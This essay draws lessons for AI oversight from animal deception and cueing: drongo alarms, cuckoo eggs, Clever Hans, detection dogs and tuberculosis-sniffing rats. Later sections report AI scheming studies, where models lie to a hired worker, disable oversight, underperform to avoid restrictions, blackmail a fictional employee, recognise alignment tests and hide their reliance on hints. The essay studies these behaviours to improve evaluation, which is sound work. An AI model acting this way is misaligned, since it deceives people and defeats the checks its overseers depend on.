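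The victims can be better off fleeing even when most of the alarms are false. Suppose an alarm is true with probability *q*, an animal that ignores a true alarm loses *L*, and an animal that flees loses *c* whether or not there is a predator. Ignoring an alarm then has an expected loss of *qL*, so fleeing is better when *q* is greater than *c*/*L*. If being caught is a loss of 100 and missing a meal is a loss of 2, fleeing is better when more than 2% of alarms are true.

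| Share of alarms that are false | Expected cost of ignoring one | Cost of fleeing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 | Flee |
| 90% | 10 | 2 | Flee |
| 97% | 3 | 2 | Flee |
| 98% | 2 | 2 | No difference |
| 99% | 1 | 2 | Ignore |

If a listener loses 2 units by fleeing and 100 by ignoring a true alarm, it should flee even when 97% of alarms are false. With a single true alarm and no false ones, fleeing means losing 2 instead of 100. If a drongo adds 40 false alarms, the listener loses 82 by fleeing from all 41, which is still better than losing 100 by ignoring them all. The drongo can therefore take most of the value of its own warnings before the listener would do better to stop responding. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* reports that pied babblers, which forage near drongos, are in this position. Drongo alarms improve their defence against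 predators, but the babblers have to put up with the false ones.

The listener could also look around before deciding. If looking carries a loss of *k* and reveals the truth in time, the expected loss is *k* + *qc*, because the listener then flees only from real predators. At *q* = 3%, this beats fleeing every time as long as *k* is less than 1.94, so almost any check with a smaller loss than the missed meal is worthwhile. But looking may take too long. If a listener that stops to look is caught in half of the cases where the predator is real, the expected loss rises by 1.5, and the check is worthwhile only if *k* is less than about 0.44. Liars do best where mistakes are disastrous and checking is slow. A person who must quickly decide whether to act on an AI system's warning of an emergency could be vulnerable for the same reason.

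### Deciding whose alarms to trust

The calculation treats all alarms alike, but a listener can do better by judging which are more likely to be true. Siberian jays live in small groups and defend their territories against neighbours. Neighbours sometimes intrude and give the call for a perched hawk when there isn't one, to get at food. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played recordings of this call to breeding birds that were feeding alone.

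When the call came from a bird that had once lived in the same group, the listener left after an average of 0.3 seconds and stayed away for more than seven minutes. Listeners took about nine seconds to leave after a stranger's call and returned after about three minutes. In a second experiment, birds reacted to neighbours much as they did to strangers. The jays meet their neighbours about once a day, so familiarity alone did not make them trust a caller. The strangers had never deceived them, so the jays weren't relying only on their own experience of each caller.

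The jays seem to trust birds that once shared their interests. But calls from former group members also sounded more like one another, so the jays may follow a simpler rule, such as trusting calls that resemble their own. That rule would work just as well until a neighbour learned to imitate the group. The experiment with former group members had only 12 listeners.

Cunha and Griesser give figures that can be used in the alarm calculation. In their study population, observers recorded a false call about every five days and a perched hawk about once every 8.5 months, or roughly 52 false calls for each hawk. Even if a neighbour called at every hawk, fewer than 2% of neighbours' calls would be true. A jay would then be better off fleeing only if being caught were more than about 53 times as harmful as fleeing. Nobody has measured that ratio, and the rates reflect what people observed, not what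 each jay heard. The jays still responded to neighbours, leaving sooner after a neighbour's call than the 45 seconds or so they took on average when they heard no call.

In an earlier experiment, breeders accompanied by young birds fled immediately when they heard strangers' calls. Cunha and Griesser think this is because the young learn what the call means by watching adults respond. Another possible explanation is that a parent has more to lose when its young are present, since a higher *L* makes it worth responding to less reliable alarms.

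Monkeys may use the situation to judge whether an alarm call is false. Tufted capuchins give false alarms when competing for food, and others often ignore alarms given at such times (Wheeler and Hammerschmidt 2012, *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*). The study examined whether listeners rely on the context or on subtle differences in the sound. Not every species seems to have this defence. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* reports that false alarms increased with competition, but so did the response to them. The call may also express distress rather than warn of a predator, in which case it isn't necessarily a lie.

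### Drongos that change the call

Each of these defences depends on recognizing something about the source, such as who is calling or when. A deceiver can get around it by changing whatever the listener has learned to distrust. Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014), in *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, found that drongos do this. They observed 688 attempts by the birds to take food from other animals in the Kalahari. Drongos have their own alarm calls and can also imitate those of many other species, including their victims. When a victim stopped responding to one alarm, a drongo would often try another.

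The researchers also played alarm calls to pied babblers to test whether changing the call mattered. The babblers responded less when they heard the same call repeatedly, but a different call restored their response. They had learned to discount a particular call rather than the drongo making it. Takaoka's dogs also regained their trust when the person changed, although they really were dealing with someone new.

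A drongo can do this by repeating a call that works and trying another when it fails, without understanding what a babbler believes. That makes drongos a closer parallel to a language model in training than the people who misled the dogs, because those people followed a script. Bowkis and colleagues expect training to leave behind hard-to-notice errors, which don't require the model to intend anything either. The babblers' experience suggests that a drop in detected deception is weak evidence that deception has stopped.

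The comparison has limits. The babblers can't punish a drongo, inspect its brain or replace it with a more honest one. Their problem is also fairly small, because the drongo takes an occasional meal and has little to gain from driving them away.

### Cuckoo eggs and host signatures

Drongos are also deceived by African cuckoos, which lay their eggs in drongo nests. Drongos that fail to notice raise a cuckoo instead of their own young. Cuckoos and their hosts have been adapting to each other for a very long time, so we can study them to see which defences still work against a deceiver that keeps improving.

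The contest usually begins with a host that accepts almost any egg. Dunnocks, small European songbirds, will sit on a common cuckoo's egg that looks nothing like their own blue ones. Once some hosts start throwing out odd eggs, the cuckoos whose eggs look most like the host's leave more offspring, and the match improves over many generations. This is why common cuckoos that use different hosts lay different-looking eggs. As the match improves, hosts that are better at spotting cuckoo eggs raise more of their own young.

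Closer inspection eventually stops being enough, because a host that rejects any slightly unusual egg will sometimes throw out its own. This is the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity again. Some hosts adjust to the risk of parasitism. Reed warblers, for example, are more likely to reject a foreign egg if they have seen a cuckoo at the nest.

Another defence is to make the real eggs harder to copy. Each female drongo lays eggs with much the same colour and markings every time, but these vary enormously between females, so they work like signatures. A cuckoo's egg can look like a drongo's and still not match the eggs in the nest where it is laid. If drongo eggs came in 20 equally common types and a cuckoo copied one perfectly, its egg would match in only one nest out of 20. Jess Lund, Tanmay Dixit and colleagues studied drongos in Zambia and estimated in 2023 that the birds reject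 about 94% of African cuckoo eggs, even though the cuckoos imitate the whole range of drongo eggs very well.

The drongo succeeds because it knows what its own eggs look like and the cuckoo doesn't. The cuckoo also can't try different egg patterns on the same drongo until one works, the way a drongo can try different alarm calls on babblers. For a supervisor, this suggests keeping some checks secret and varying them from case to case. These measures would help less against an agent that could make many attempts and see which ones passed.

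A host can also defend its nest without detecting the deception, if it is willing to attack the animal that the deceiver imitates. African cuckoos look somewhat like hawks, which could frighten a host away. *Aggressive hosts are undeterred by a cuckoo's hawk mimicry* reports an experiment with models of cuckoos, hawks, harmless doves and egg-eating snakes placed near drongo nests. The resemblance to a hawk did not deter the drongos. A cuckoo gains little from looking like a hawk if the host will attack hawks, but this defence is only available to hosts that can risk confronting a real one.

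A strong defence at one stage can leave another undefended. Many host birds that reject an egg that differs slightly from their own will feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their young.

### Magic tricks shown to jays

Deception often depends on what the victim expects, and different kinds of observers may expect different things. Elias Garcia-Pelegrin, Nicola Clayton and colleagues tested this in 2021 by showing sleight-of-hand tricks to people and to six Eurasian jays, members of the crow family that hide food and steal it from one another. The jays had learned to choose the hand that held a worm.

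Two of the tricks work because people who see a familiar hand movement tend to assume that an object has passed from one hand to the other. In the French drop, the magician appears to take the object from one hand with the other but leaves it where it was. In palming, the magician pretends to pass the object across while keeping it hidden in the palm. The third trick, the fast pass, does move the object, but too quickly for the observer to follow.

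People fell for all three, but the jays fell only for the fast pass. Jays have no hands and probably had no strong expectation about what the movements meant, so the pretended transfers didn't mislead them. A later study by some of the same researchers supports this explanation. Capuchins and squirrel monkeys, which can grip between thumb and finger to some extent, usually fell for the French drop, while marmosets, whose thumbs don't work that way, rarely did.

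A judge can therefore be less capable than a person overall and still see through a trick that fools people. This gives some reason to have different kinds of judge examine the same work, since they may have different blind spots. But magicians developed these tricks over centuries by learning what fools people, and nobody has put comparable effort into fooling jays. The fast pass fooled jays too, and a magician who could practise on them and watch which hand they chose would presumably find other tricks that work.

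## Supervisors who unknowingly give away the answer

A judge can also be fooled when nobody means to deceive. If the person asking a question knows the answer, the subject may be able to get it from that person instead of working it out. A correct response then shows very little about what the subject can do.

### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a retired Berlin schoolteacher, spent about four years teaching his horse Hans as if he were a child, using wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. Hans answered by tapping a hoof, and seemed able to add, read, name the day of the week for a date and recognize musical notes. In September 1904 a commission that included a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo watched for signals, found none, and ruled out both tricks and any familiar kind of unintentional signal. In some of the commission's tests, the questioner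 didn't know the answer.

In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes the stricter experiments he ran that autumn, which compared questions whose answer the questioner knew with questions whose answer nobody present knew. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when nobody knew |
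|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers on cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word on placards | 100% of 14 | 0% of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 94% of 31 | 10% of 31 |
| Counting balls | 100% of 8 | 0% of 8 |

Hans evidently needed someone who knew the answer, but these results don't show how he got it from them. Von Osten thought the horse could hear questions that he only spoke inwardly. His evidence came from tests in which he knew which result he expected each time. Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong when von Osten believed he had blocked the sound, for example with ear-muffs, and all 28 right when von Osten believed the sound could get through. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans sometimes answered correctly with his ears covered, and he did just as well when Pfungst didn't ask the question at all, even inwardly.

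Pfungst then tested whether Hans needed to see the questioner by fitting him with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, but in only two of the 35 in which he certainly couldn't. Earlier tests with smaller blinders had given a less clear result, because Hans strained to see round them, and in 39 of 108 tests Pfungst couldn't tell whether he had seen the questioner. Hans was right in 72% of those uncertain cases. Counting them as tests without sight would have raised his score without sight in the smaller blinders from 24% to about 53%, and might have led someone to conclude that he didn't need to see.

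Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they were waiting for, they relaxed, their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 13, stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. When Pfungst asked how many angles a hexagon has, Hans answered 6, 2 or 27, depending on which number Pfungst had in mind.

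Pfungst had been giving the cue himself before he discovered it. To find out how common this was, he played the horse's part in a laboratory, tapping with his hand while each of 25 people concentrated on a number. All but two made the same sort of movement, rarely as large as a millimetre, and none of them worked out what he was looking for.

Hans could have passed the commission's tests by picking up cues from bystanders. Keeping the answer from the questioner isn't enough if a bystander knows it. Pfungst describes sessions in which a man who didn't know the number set Hans tapping by leaning forward, and a companion who did know it stopped him by moving his head. Hans got four of 14 calendar questions right, and for those four his keeper was present and knew the day.

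Von Osten meant to reward arithmetic, but he gave Hans carrots for tapping the right number of times, which Hans could do by watching people. This is reward hacking, although Hans had no way of knowing what the reward was for. The people were far better at arithmetic, but Hans was better at noticing tiny movements, which nobody had thought to test, and that one advantage was enough to mislead them.

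### Detection dogs and their handlers

The handler of a detection dog relies on an ability that people lack. The dog signals a find with a trained alert, such as sitting or barking, which the handler has to recognize and report.

Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested 18 teams trained to find drugs, explosives or both. Each team did two sets of four short searches. The researchers told handlers that a piece of paper marked the location of a scent in two of the four search conditions. But there were no drugs or explosives anywhere, so every alert was false. One condition had only the paper, one had only a decoy (hidden food or a toy to attract the dog), one had both in the same place, and one had neither.

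The handlers reported 225 alerts. According to the trade site AviationPros, only 21 of the 144 searches ended without an alert. When there was a paper marker, handlers reported more alerts at the marked spot than elsewhere, and the marker influenced where they reported alerts more than the decoys did. The dogs didn't know what the marker was supposed to mean, so the handlers' beliefs most likely explain the pattern.

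Searches without any alert were more common when there was no marker, but the average number of alerts did not differ between the four conditions. Intagliata therefore went too far in *Handlers' Beliefs Can Influence Bomb Dog Alerts* by reporting that the dogs gave more false alarms when their handlers believed there was something to find. The handlers had reason to expect scents in the unmarked areas too, and without a group who believed an area was empty, the experiment can't show how many of the 225 false alerts came from belief.

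Lit and colleagues counted the alerts that handlers called, and nobody scored the dogs' behaviour separately, so the study also can't distinguish between two ways the paper marker could have had its effect. A handler who slowed down near the marker may have prompted the dog to alert, which would mean the supervisor changed what the agent did. Or a handler may have seen the dog sniff there and called it an alert when it wasn't one, which would mean the supervisor misread an agent that did nothing wrong.

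In *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (2020), DeChant, Ford and Hall point out that limitation and used video to observe the dogs as well. They also gave handlers true information instead of deceiving them. Twenty professional teams and 39 sport teams searched three areas. The first two areas each contained one target, and the third contained none. About half the handlers knew that there were two targets and one empty area, and the others knew only that there were three areas to search.

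Sport handlers without this information searched the empty area for 69 seconds longer than those who had it, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often. But neither they nor the uninformed professionals reported more false alerts than their informed counterparts. Overall, about half the sport teams and 40% of the professional teams had a false alert in the empty area.

This null result counts against the idea that a dog's alerts reflect whatever its handler knows. But the information may not have changed the handlers' beliefs much. In a survey afterwards, the two groups reported similar expectations about the third area. Many teams had missed an earlier target, so a handler who knew the total could reasonably think that one was still to come. Only eight of the informed sport handlers had found both targets and could deduce that the last area was empty, and two of those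 eight called a false alert there anyway.

DeChant and colleagues also had 53 of the teams do one search while a researcher who knew the target's location watched, and another while she faced the wall. The teams were about equally accurate in both, so an observer who knows the answer doesn't necessarily give it away. But this researcher was familiar with unintentional cueing, and one search of each kind per team was too few to reveal a small effect.

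### Pet dogs and their owners

In the standard pointing task, the owner often sits right behind the dog, so a slight nudge or change of grip could explain some of the dog's success. Schmidjell, Range and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* with 69 pet dogs, each of which chose between two containers about 20 times. Both containers always held food, but the owners believed that only one did, and the researchers asked them not to influence their dogs.

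Some owners believed their dog should follow the experimenter's pointing. Others believed the food was in the other container and that the dog should ignore the pointing and use its nose. A third group wore blindfolds and earphones. The dogs followed the pointing about equally often in all three groups. In a fourth group nobody pointed, but the experimenter told the owner which container supposedly held the food, and those dogs chose at random.

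A second experiment, with 31 other dogs, showed that owners could steer their dogs if they tried. Ten of 16 dogs reliably went where their owner sent them when nobody had pointed. When the experimenter had first pointed to the other container, only two of 15 did.

These results make it less likely that hidden cues from owners explain how dogs follow pointing, but they don't rule out that dogs could learn to use such cues. Hans had earned carrots for years by watching his questioners. The dogs sat facing away from their owners and found food in whichever container they chose, so they had less chance to see a cue and nothing to gain by following it.

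### The ape sign-language projects

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers tried to teach apes human language using signs or tokens. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as a warning about how a whole field can mislead itself. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee named Washoe like a child, and she learned 132 signs. Francine Patterson called herself the mother of a gorilla named Koko and credited Koko with more than a thousand signs.

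In the most famous anecdote, Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. She may have invented a compound word, or she may have named the water and then the bird. Her 132 signs can form more than 17,000 ordered pairs, so an ape that signs all day will probably produce a few that seem inspired. To judge the swan episode, we would need to know how often her combinations made no sense, but according to Summerfield and colleagues, researchers noted down the feats that impressed them most.

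Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, at first hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. He documented Nim's training sessions so he could analyse them statistically. When he reviewed the videos, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the appropriate signs. Nim's famous "sentence" of 16 signs mostly repeated "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". Terrace's simpler explanation was that Nim had learned to keep signing until a treat arrived. After he published his results, funders abandoned the field.

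Summerfield and colleagues compare the trainers' prompting to the Clever Hans effect, but they wrongly say the horse's cue was an exhalation. Pfungst tested breathing and found it made no difference.

Blind testing deals with prompting, but it doesn't stop researchers from reporting only the best moments. To prevent that, they have to record every attempt and decide beforehand what will count as success. Nim's failure doesn't settle what other apes, such as Kanzi, understood.

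### Does research on AI scheming repeat these mistakes?

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think research on AI scheming has similar weaknesses. They use "scheming" to mean that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They argue that the seriousness of this risk is a reason to demand better evidence.

In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind so that the worker would do it. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. GPT-4 still produced the lie, but it didn't come up with the whole scheme.

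Other studies put models in fictional scenarios. In one, researchers told models to achieve their goal "at all costs", and the models sometimes took unethical steps, such as disabling a mechanism for overseeing them. Like the questioner's head movement, such an instruction could indicate what response the scenario calls for. Running the same scenario without the instruction would show how much difference it makes. Some studies do make such comparisons. In one described by Summerfield and colleagues, a model did worse on a test when it had read that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment than when it had not.

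Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who worked on several of the criticized papers, accepted much of this but replied that the need for a comparison depends on the claim. He considers comparison conditions essential for estimating how likely a model is to misbehave, because it is very easy to make a model misbehave by telling it to. A single demonstration can be enough to show that a model is capable of a complicated deception, if the behaviour is too sophisticated to be an accident. He thinks comparisons matter least in red-teaming, where researchers deliberately look for failures, because one failure disproves the claim that a model always behaves as specified. He classes a well-known experiment in which a model blackmailed a fictional employee as red-teaming.

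He seems to be right about red-teaming, but Clever Hans is a reason to be careful with claims about capability. Hans's answers were far too accurate to be chance, but they didn't show that he could do arithmetic, because his questioners were supplying them. A single demonstration shows that a model has a capability only if researchers can also rule out that the difficult part came from the prompt or from a person helping the model.

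The two sides disagree more sharply about whether to describe models as having beliefs and goals. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model in a scenario to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. Hubinger replies that a character's beliefs and goals still matter, because people mostly interact with the model's default character.

### Blind testing in practice

Blind testing works because people can't give away what they don't know. A questioner who doesn't know the sum may still move his head, but he will do it at the right tap only by luck. The definition in *Double-Blind Assessment*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets a strict standard for detection dogs, requiring that neither the handler nor the assessor know where the target is, or whether there is one. By that definition, even the search in which DeChant's researcher faced the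 wall was not fully blind, because she knew where the target was.

Working teams often use a weaker version of blind testing, in which the evaluator knows the answer but the handler doesn't. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* explains that this lets the evaluator tell the handler straight away whether to reward the dog. But the evaluator's behaviour can cue both the handler and the dog. In a fully blind test, nobody in the room knows whether the dog has earned a reward. Trainers whose rats sniff coded samples for tuberculosis have the same problem.

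Handlers of explosives dogs often knew where the explosives were hidden during training, according to FIU News' *New study reveals gaps in bomb sniffing dog training resources*. Sucher, Medrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Insights from the field* that many handlers worried that routine training was too simple or predictable. One handler described searching about 500 cars that contained no explosives, which is hard to reproduce in a training session.

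A dog can also learn from the test setting itself. Some handlers Sucher and colleagues interviewed thought their dogs had alerted to unfamiliar objects because anything unusual in that kind of setting generally earned a reward. Keeping the handler and evaluator from knowing the answer would not prevent that, since the dog isn't taking its cue from them.

### Models that recognize tests

Language models can detect the setting too. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which researchers showed models a conversation and asked whether it came from a test. The models identified the tests with high sensitivity. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation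 tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave.

A model that recognizes an alignment evaluation can pass it even if the people running it give no cues, because the right response is nearly always to behave well. Hans could not pass a blind test, because the correct number of taps changed from one question to the next and he needed someone present who knew it.

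The 96% figure comes only from testing, so it should be compared with the rate in ordinary use. If the model suspects a test almost as often when it is doing real work, its suspicion doesn't help it tell the two apart. The model may also consider that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Evaluators could check for a change by giving a model the same task in versions that look more or less like a test, or by mixing test cases into real work. But then they have to make tests that the model can't distinguish from real work, which becomes harder as models get better at noticing small differences.

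### Models that echo the user

The nearest AI parallel to what Hans did is sycophancy, in which a model adopts whatever view the user seems to hold. Summerfield and colleagues' 2025 paper describes a closely related experiment in which researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with or without a hint about the answer, such as the answer a person had given. The hint often made a model switch to the hinted answer, but the model's written reasoning mentioned relying on it in only 20–30% of cases.

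As in Pfungst's experiments, the comparison shows how much the answer depends on a cue. Hans couldn't add, so he had no answer of his own to give up, but a model that would have answered correctly without the hint may give the hinted answer instead. Following a hint can be sensible, since another person's answer is some evidence. But someone reading the model's reasoning would usually think it had reached the answer independently.

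A supervisor who can't do the task can't give away the correct answer, but will often have a guess. If the model picks up the guess and repeats it, the supervisor may take this as confirmation, as von Osten did when Hans seemed to prove his theory about hearing. Asking the question before expressing a view therefore helps. A supervisor who has already expressed one can put the question to two fresh copies of the model, telling one that the user favours the guessed answer and the other that the user rejects it. If each copy sides with its user, neither response is good evidence about whether the answer is right.

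## Tuberculosis-detecting rats and other animals trained to do what trainers cannot

A supervisor who doesn't know the right answer can't accidentally reveal it, but also can't easily tell which answers to reward. People who train animals to smell disease or explosives have this problem because they can't smell tuberculosis or a buried mine themselves. They have to get the right answers from another source, and often the best one they can afford is wrong in many cases.

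APOPO, a Belgian nonprofit based in Morogoro, Tanzania, trains African giant pouched rats to detect landmines and tuberculosis. The rats surpass their trainers only in their sense of smell. But their tuberculosis work is unusually similar to the problem a supervisor faces when training an agent on labels that may be less accurate than the agent's own judgement.

### How the rats work

Clinics in Tanzania have long relied on smear microscopy, in which a technician stains a smear of sputum (mucus coughed up from the lungs) and looks for tuberculosis bacteria. A positive result is nearly always right, but the test misses many patients, especially those with few bacteria in their sputum.

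APOPO collects the samples after the clinic has tested them, heats them to kill the bacteria, and puts them in pots under a row of ten holes in the floor of a long cage. A rat walks along the cage sniffing each hole. It signals tuberculosis by keeping its nose over a sample for three seconds (five in the earlier studies).

A rat that flags a sample gets some mashed banana if the clinic found tuberculosis in it and nothing if the clinic didn't, even if the patient is infected. Staff then retest the samples that the rats flagged but the clinic had cleared, and report any confirmed cases to the clinic.

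This arrangement relies on microscopy mainly for positive results, which are trustworthy. Trainers feed the rat when it picks out a sample that tested positive, and neither feed nor punish it when the sample tested negative. One weakness is that the rat gets no food for finding a case that microscopy missed. If those cases smell different, perhaps fainter, the rat could learn to ignore them.

### Ten rats compared with clinic microscopy

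Mahoney, Weetjens and colleagues (2012), in *Pouched Rats' Detection of Tuberculosis in Human Sputum*, tested ten experienced rats on 910 samples from 456 patients. Each rat sniffed every sample twice. Each session included 70 samples, seven of which the clinics had found to contain tuberculosis, and a rat could earn food only for those seven.

The researchers also tried to grow bacteria from every sample, which took up to eight weeks, and used PCR, a method that copies and detects DNA, to identify what grew. This gave them a much better reference than the clinics had.

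| | Infected patients found | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic microscopy | 47 of 81 | 58.0% | 99.5% | 78.8% |
| Average rat | 57.1 of 81 | 70.5% | 80.5% | 75.5% |

The average rat had slightly lower balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) than the clinics whose results had determined its rewards. It found about ten more infected patients but also flagged about 80 uninfected ones. As a result, only 42% of the patients it flagged had tuberculosis, compared with 96% of those flagged by microscopy.

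These figures aren't exact. The paper's abstract gives microscopy's specificity as 97.3%, and the patient counts add up to 490 although only 456 people gave samples. A three-point difference in balanced accuracy therefore doesn't mean much.

Using all ten rats together doesn't obviously help, at least by this measure. The researchers could count a patient as positive if a single rat flagged one of the samples, or require several rats to agree.

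| Rats that must agree | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5% | 49.1% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 81.9% | 64.6% | 73.3% |
| 4 | 73.5% | 80.7% | 77.1% |
| 8 | 62.7% | 94.6% | 78.6% |
| 10 | 54.2% | 98.1% | 76.2% |

No threshold for the number of rats that must agree gives a clearly better result than microscopy. Balanced accuracy is highest at eight rats, but Mahoney and colleagues recommend a threshold of about two. The lower threshold produces more false alarms, which they can accept because a rat's signal leads to another test before any diagnosis.

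### Finding different cases and then confirming them

With a threshold of two, the rats flagged 66 of the 81 infected patients. Microscopy had found 47 of the 81, so the rats flagged at least 19 that it had missed. Confirming these patients with a second test would have increased the number of cases found by at least 40%.

The rats would also have sent about 145 uninfected patients for retesting. A perfect second test would clear all of them except any that the clinics had already wrongly diagnosed. The whole process would then have a sensitivity of at least 81.5% and a specificity of 99.5%, for a balanced accuracy of at least 90.5%, well above that of the clinics or the rats alone. The gain comes from the rats finding some patients that microscopy misses and the second test removing most of the rats' false alarms. A real second test would make some mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

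An agent can therefore be useful to a supervisor even if it is less accurate overall than the supervisor's own method, as long as it makes different mistakes and somebody can afford to check its work. For tuberculosis, the costs are favourable. *The incremental value of tuberculosis detecting African giant pouched rats* (Agizew, Soka and colleagues, 2025) reports that a rat can sniff 100 samples in less than 20 minutes, at about $1 per sample. A rapid DNA test costs about $18. If nobody could check the rats' results, clinics would have to either ignore them or treat many healthy people for tuberculosis.

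### When a correct answer counts as an error

Some of the rats' apparent false alarms were correct. Mahoney and colleagues took 60 samples that at least six rats had flagged but that culture and PCR had not confirmed as tuberculosis. They retested these with GeneXpert, an automated DNA test, along with 100 randomly chosen samples that the rats had not flagged. GeneXpert found tuberculosis in 30% of the flagged samples (18 of 60), about four times the rate in the others (7 of 100).

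When the researchers counted these patients as infected, microscopy's sensitivity fell to 48% and its specificity to 98.3%. The rats' average sensitivity was 67%, and their specificity rose to 93.5%. Balanced accuracy was now about 80% for the rats and 73% for microscopy, which had previously scored higher, although the rats' answers had not changed.

There are good reasons to treat the new figures with caution. The researchers retested only selected samples because each test was expensive, and they left the results out of their main analysis to avoid bias. They didn't retest several hundred samples that the rats hadn't flagged. If 7% of 400 such samples contained tuberculosis, that would add 28 infected samples and lower the sensitivity of both methods.

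The rise in the rats' specificity is also too large for the retest to explain. The average rat had about 80 false alarms, and the retest found tuberculosis in 23 patients previously counted as uninfected. Even if a rat had flagged all 23, its specificity would be only about 85%, so something else must also have changed in the calculation. At that specificity, the rats' balanced accuracy would be 76%, only slightly ahead of microscopy. The comparison between 30% and 7% is the better evidence that the rats were detecting cases the reference had missed.

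A weak reference test can make a perfect agent look worse than a flawed one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are infected, and the reference test catches 120 of them with no false alarms. A perfect agent flags all 200. The supervisor counts 80 of these as errors and calculates a specificity of 800 out of 880, or 91%. Another agent that copies the reference test's results scores 100% on both sensitivity and specificity. A supervisor choosing between them on these results would pick the second agent.

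For this reason, Ellis, Mulder and colleagues (2017) did not calculate the rats' specificity against clinic microscopy in *Reproducibility of African giant pouched rats detecting Mycobacterium tuberculosis*. The physicists who first marked some of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers wrong had the same problem, and solved it by rechecking their own solutions. But rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise an agent's score but not lower it. To find errors that the agent and the reference share, a supervisor also has to recheck some answers they agree on, as Mahoney and colleagues did with their 100 random samples.

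Doctors' diagnoses are some further evidence that the rats' apparent false alarms include real cases. *Use of trained African giant pouched rats* (Soka, Mwimanzi and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,401 patients whose first test at one hospital was negative. The rats flagged 1,031 of them, and a second microscopy confirmed only 144. Doctors at the hospital, who didn't know the rats' results, later diagnosed tuberculosis of the lungs in 12% of the flagged but unconfirmed patients and 9% of those the rats hadn't flagged.

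That is a small difference, and a doctor's judgement without a positive laboratory test is an uncertain standard for checking the rats. But doctors diagnosed tuberculosis elsewhere in the body equally often whether or not the rats had flagged the patient, which makes sense if the rats were smelling something in the sputum. Most of the flagged patients were neither confirmed by a laboratory nor diagnosed by a doctor, so the rats probably also raise many false alarms.

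### What the rats add in routine use

*Using giant African pouched rats to detect tuberculosis in human sputum samples* (Mahoney, Weetjens and colleagues, 2011) covers 12,329 patients whose samples the rats sniffed in 2010. Clinics had found tuberculosis in 1,671 of them. The rats flagged more patients, and APOPO's technicians confirmed tuberculosis in 716 of those, which raised the number of cases found by 42.8%.

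These 716 patients were fewer than one in five of those the clinics had cleared but the rats had flagged. The confirming test was microscopy again, so some of the others may have been real cases that it missed twice.

The 2010 programme's figures show how many cases the whole process found, but not how many of them depended on the rats. A second microscopy could have found some missed cases even without the rats. Mahoney and colleagues acknowledge this but, citing earlier work, argue that the increase is too large to be explained this way. Giving the same second test to a random sample of patients the rats hadn't flagged would have addressed the question more directly, but the programme didn't do this.

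Many clinics have since replaced microscopy with Xpert, the kind of DNA test Mahoney and colleagues used for their retest. Agizew and colleagues, who work for APOPO, examined what the rats added at 69 clinics and hospitals in 2023.

| First test at the clinic | Cases the clinic found | Further cases after rats and retesting | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | 1,302 | 767 | 59% |
| Xpert | 3,239 | 1,409 | 44% |

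As expected, the rats added less where the first test was better. But it is surprising that they still added 44%, because the confirming test was microscopy, which is usually less sensitive than Xpert. The technicians did concentrate the sputum first, which makes microscopy more sensitive. The rats also sniffed a second sample from each patient Xpert had cleared, and that sample may have contained tuberculosis when the first didn't. Microscopy can also mistake related bacteria for tuberculosis. Agizew and colleagues think a better confirming test would have found more cases, which is possible, but it might also have ruled some out. They didn't test the rats against Xpert Ultra, a more sensitive version.

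### What the rats learned from their rewards

The most careful test of the rats gave less encouraging results. In *Evaluation of Giant African Pouched Rats for Detection of Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (Reither, Jugheli and colleagues, 2015), the staff handling the rats knew nothing about the patients. The main analysis included 109 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by culture and 128 whose symptoms had cleared over five months without tuberculosis treatment. When a sample counted as positive if at least two of seven rats indicated it, sensitivity was 56.9% and specificity 80.5%. This accuracy was below what the World Health Organization requires of a rapid sputum test.

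The rats did worst on infected patients whom microscopy had missed, the group for whom they would be most useful. They flagged only ten of these 29 patients (34.5%), compared with 65% of the infected patients whom microscopy had found. They also flagged about 20% of uninfected patients, so they weren't clearly better than chance at detecting the missed cases. Adding the rats' ten cases to the 80 found by microscopy in this study would have increased detection by 12.5%, far less than the roughly 40% in the other studies, though 29 patients is a small sample.

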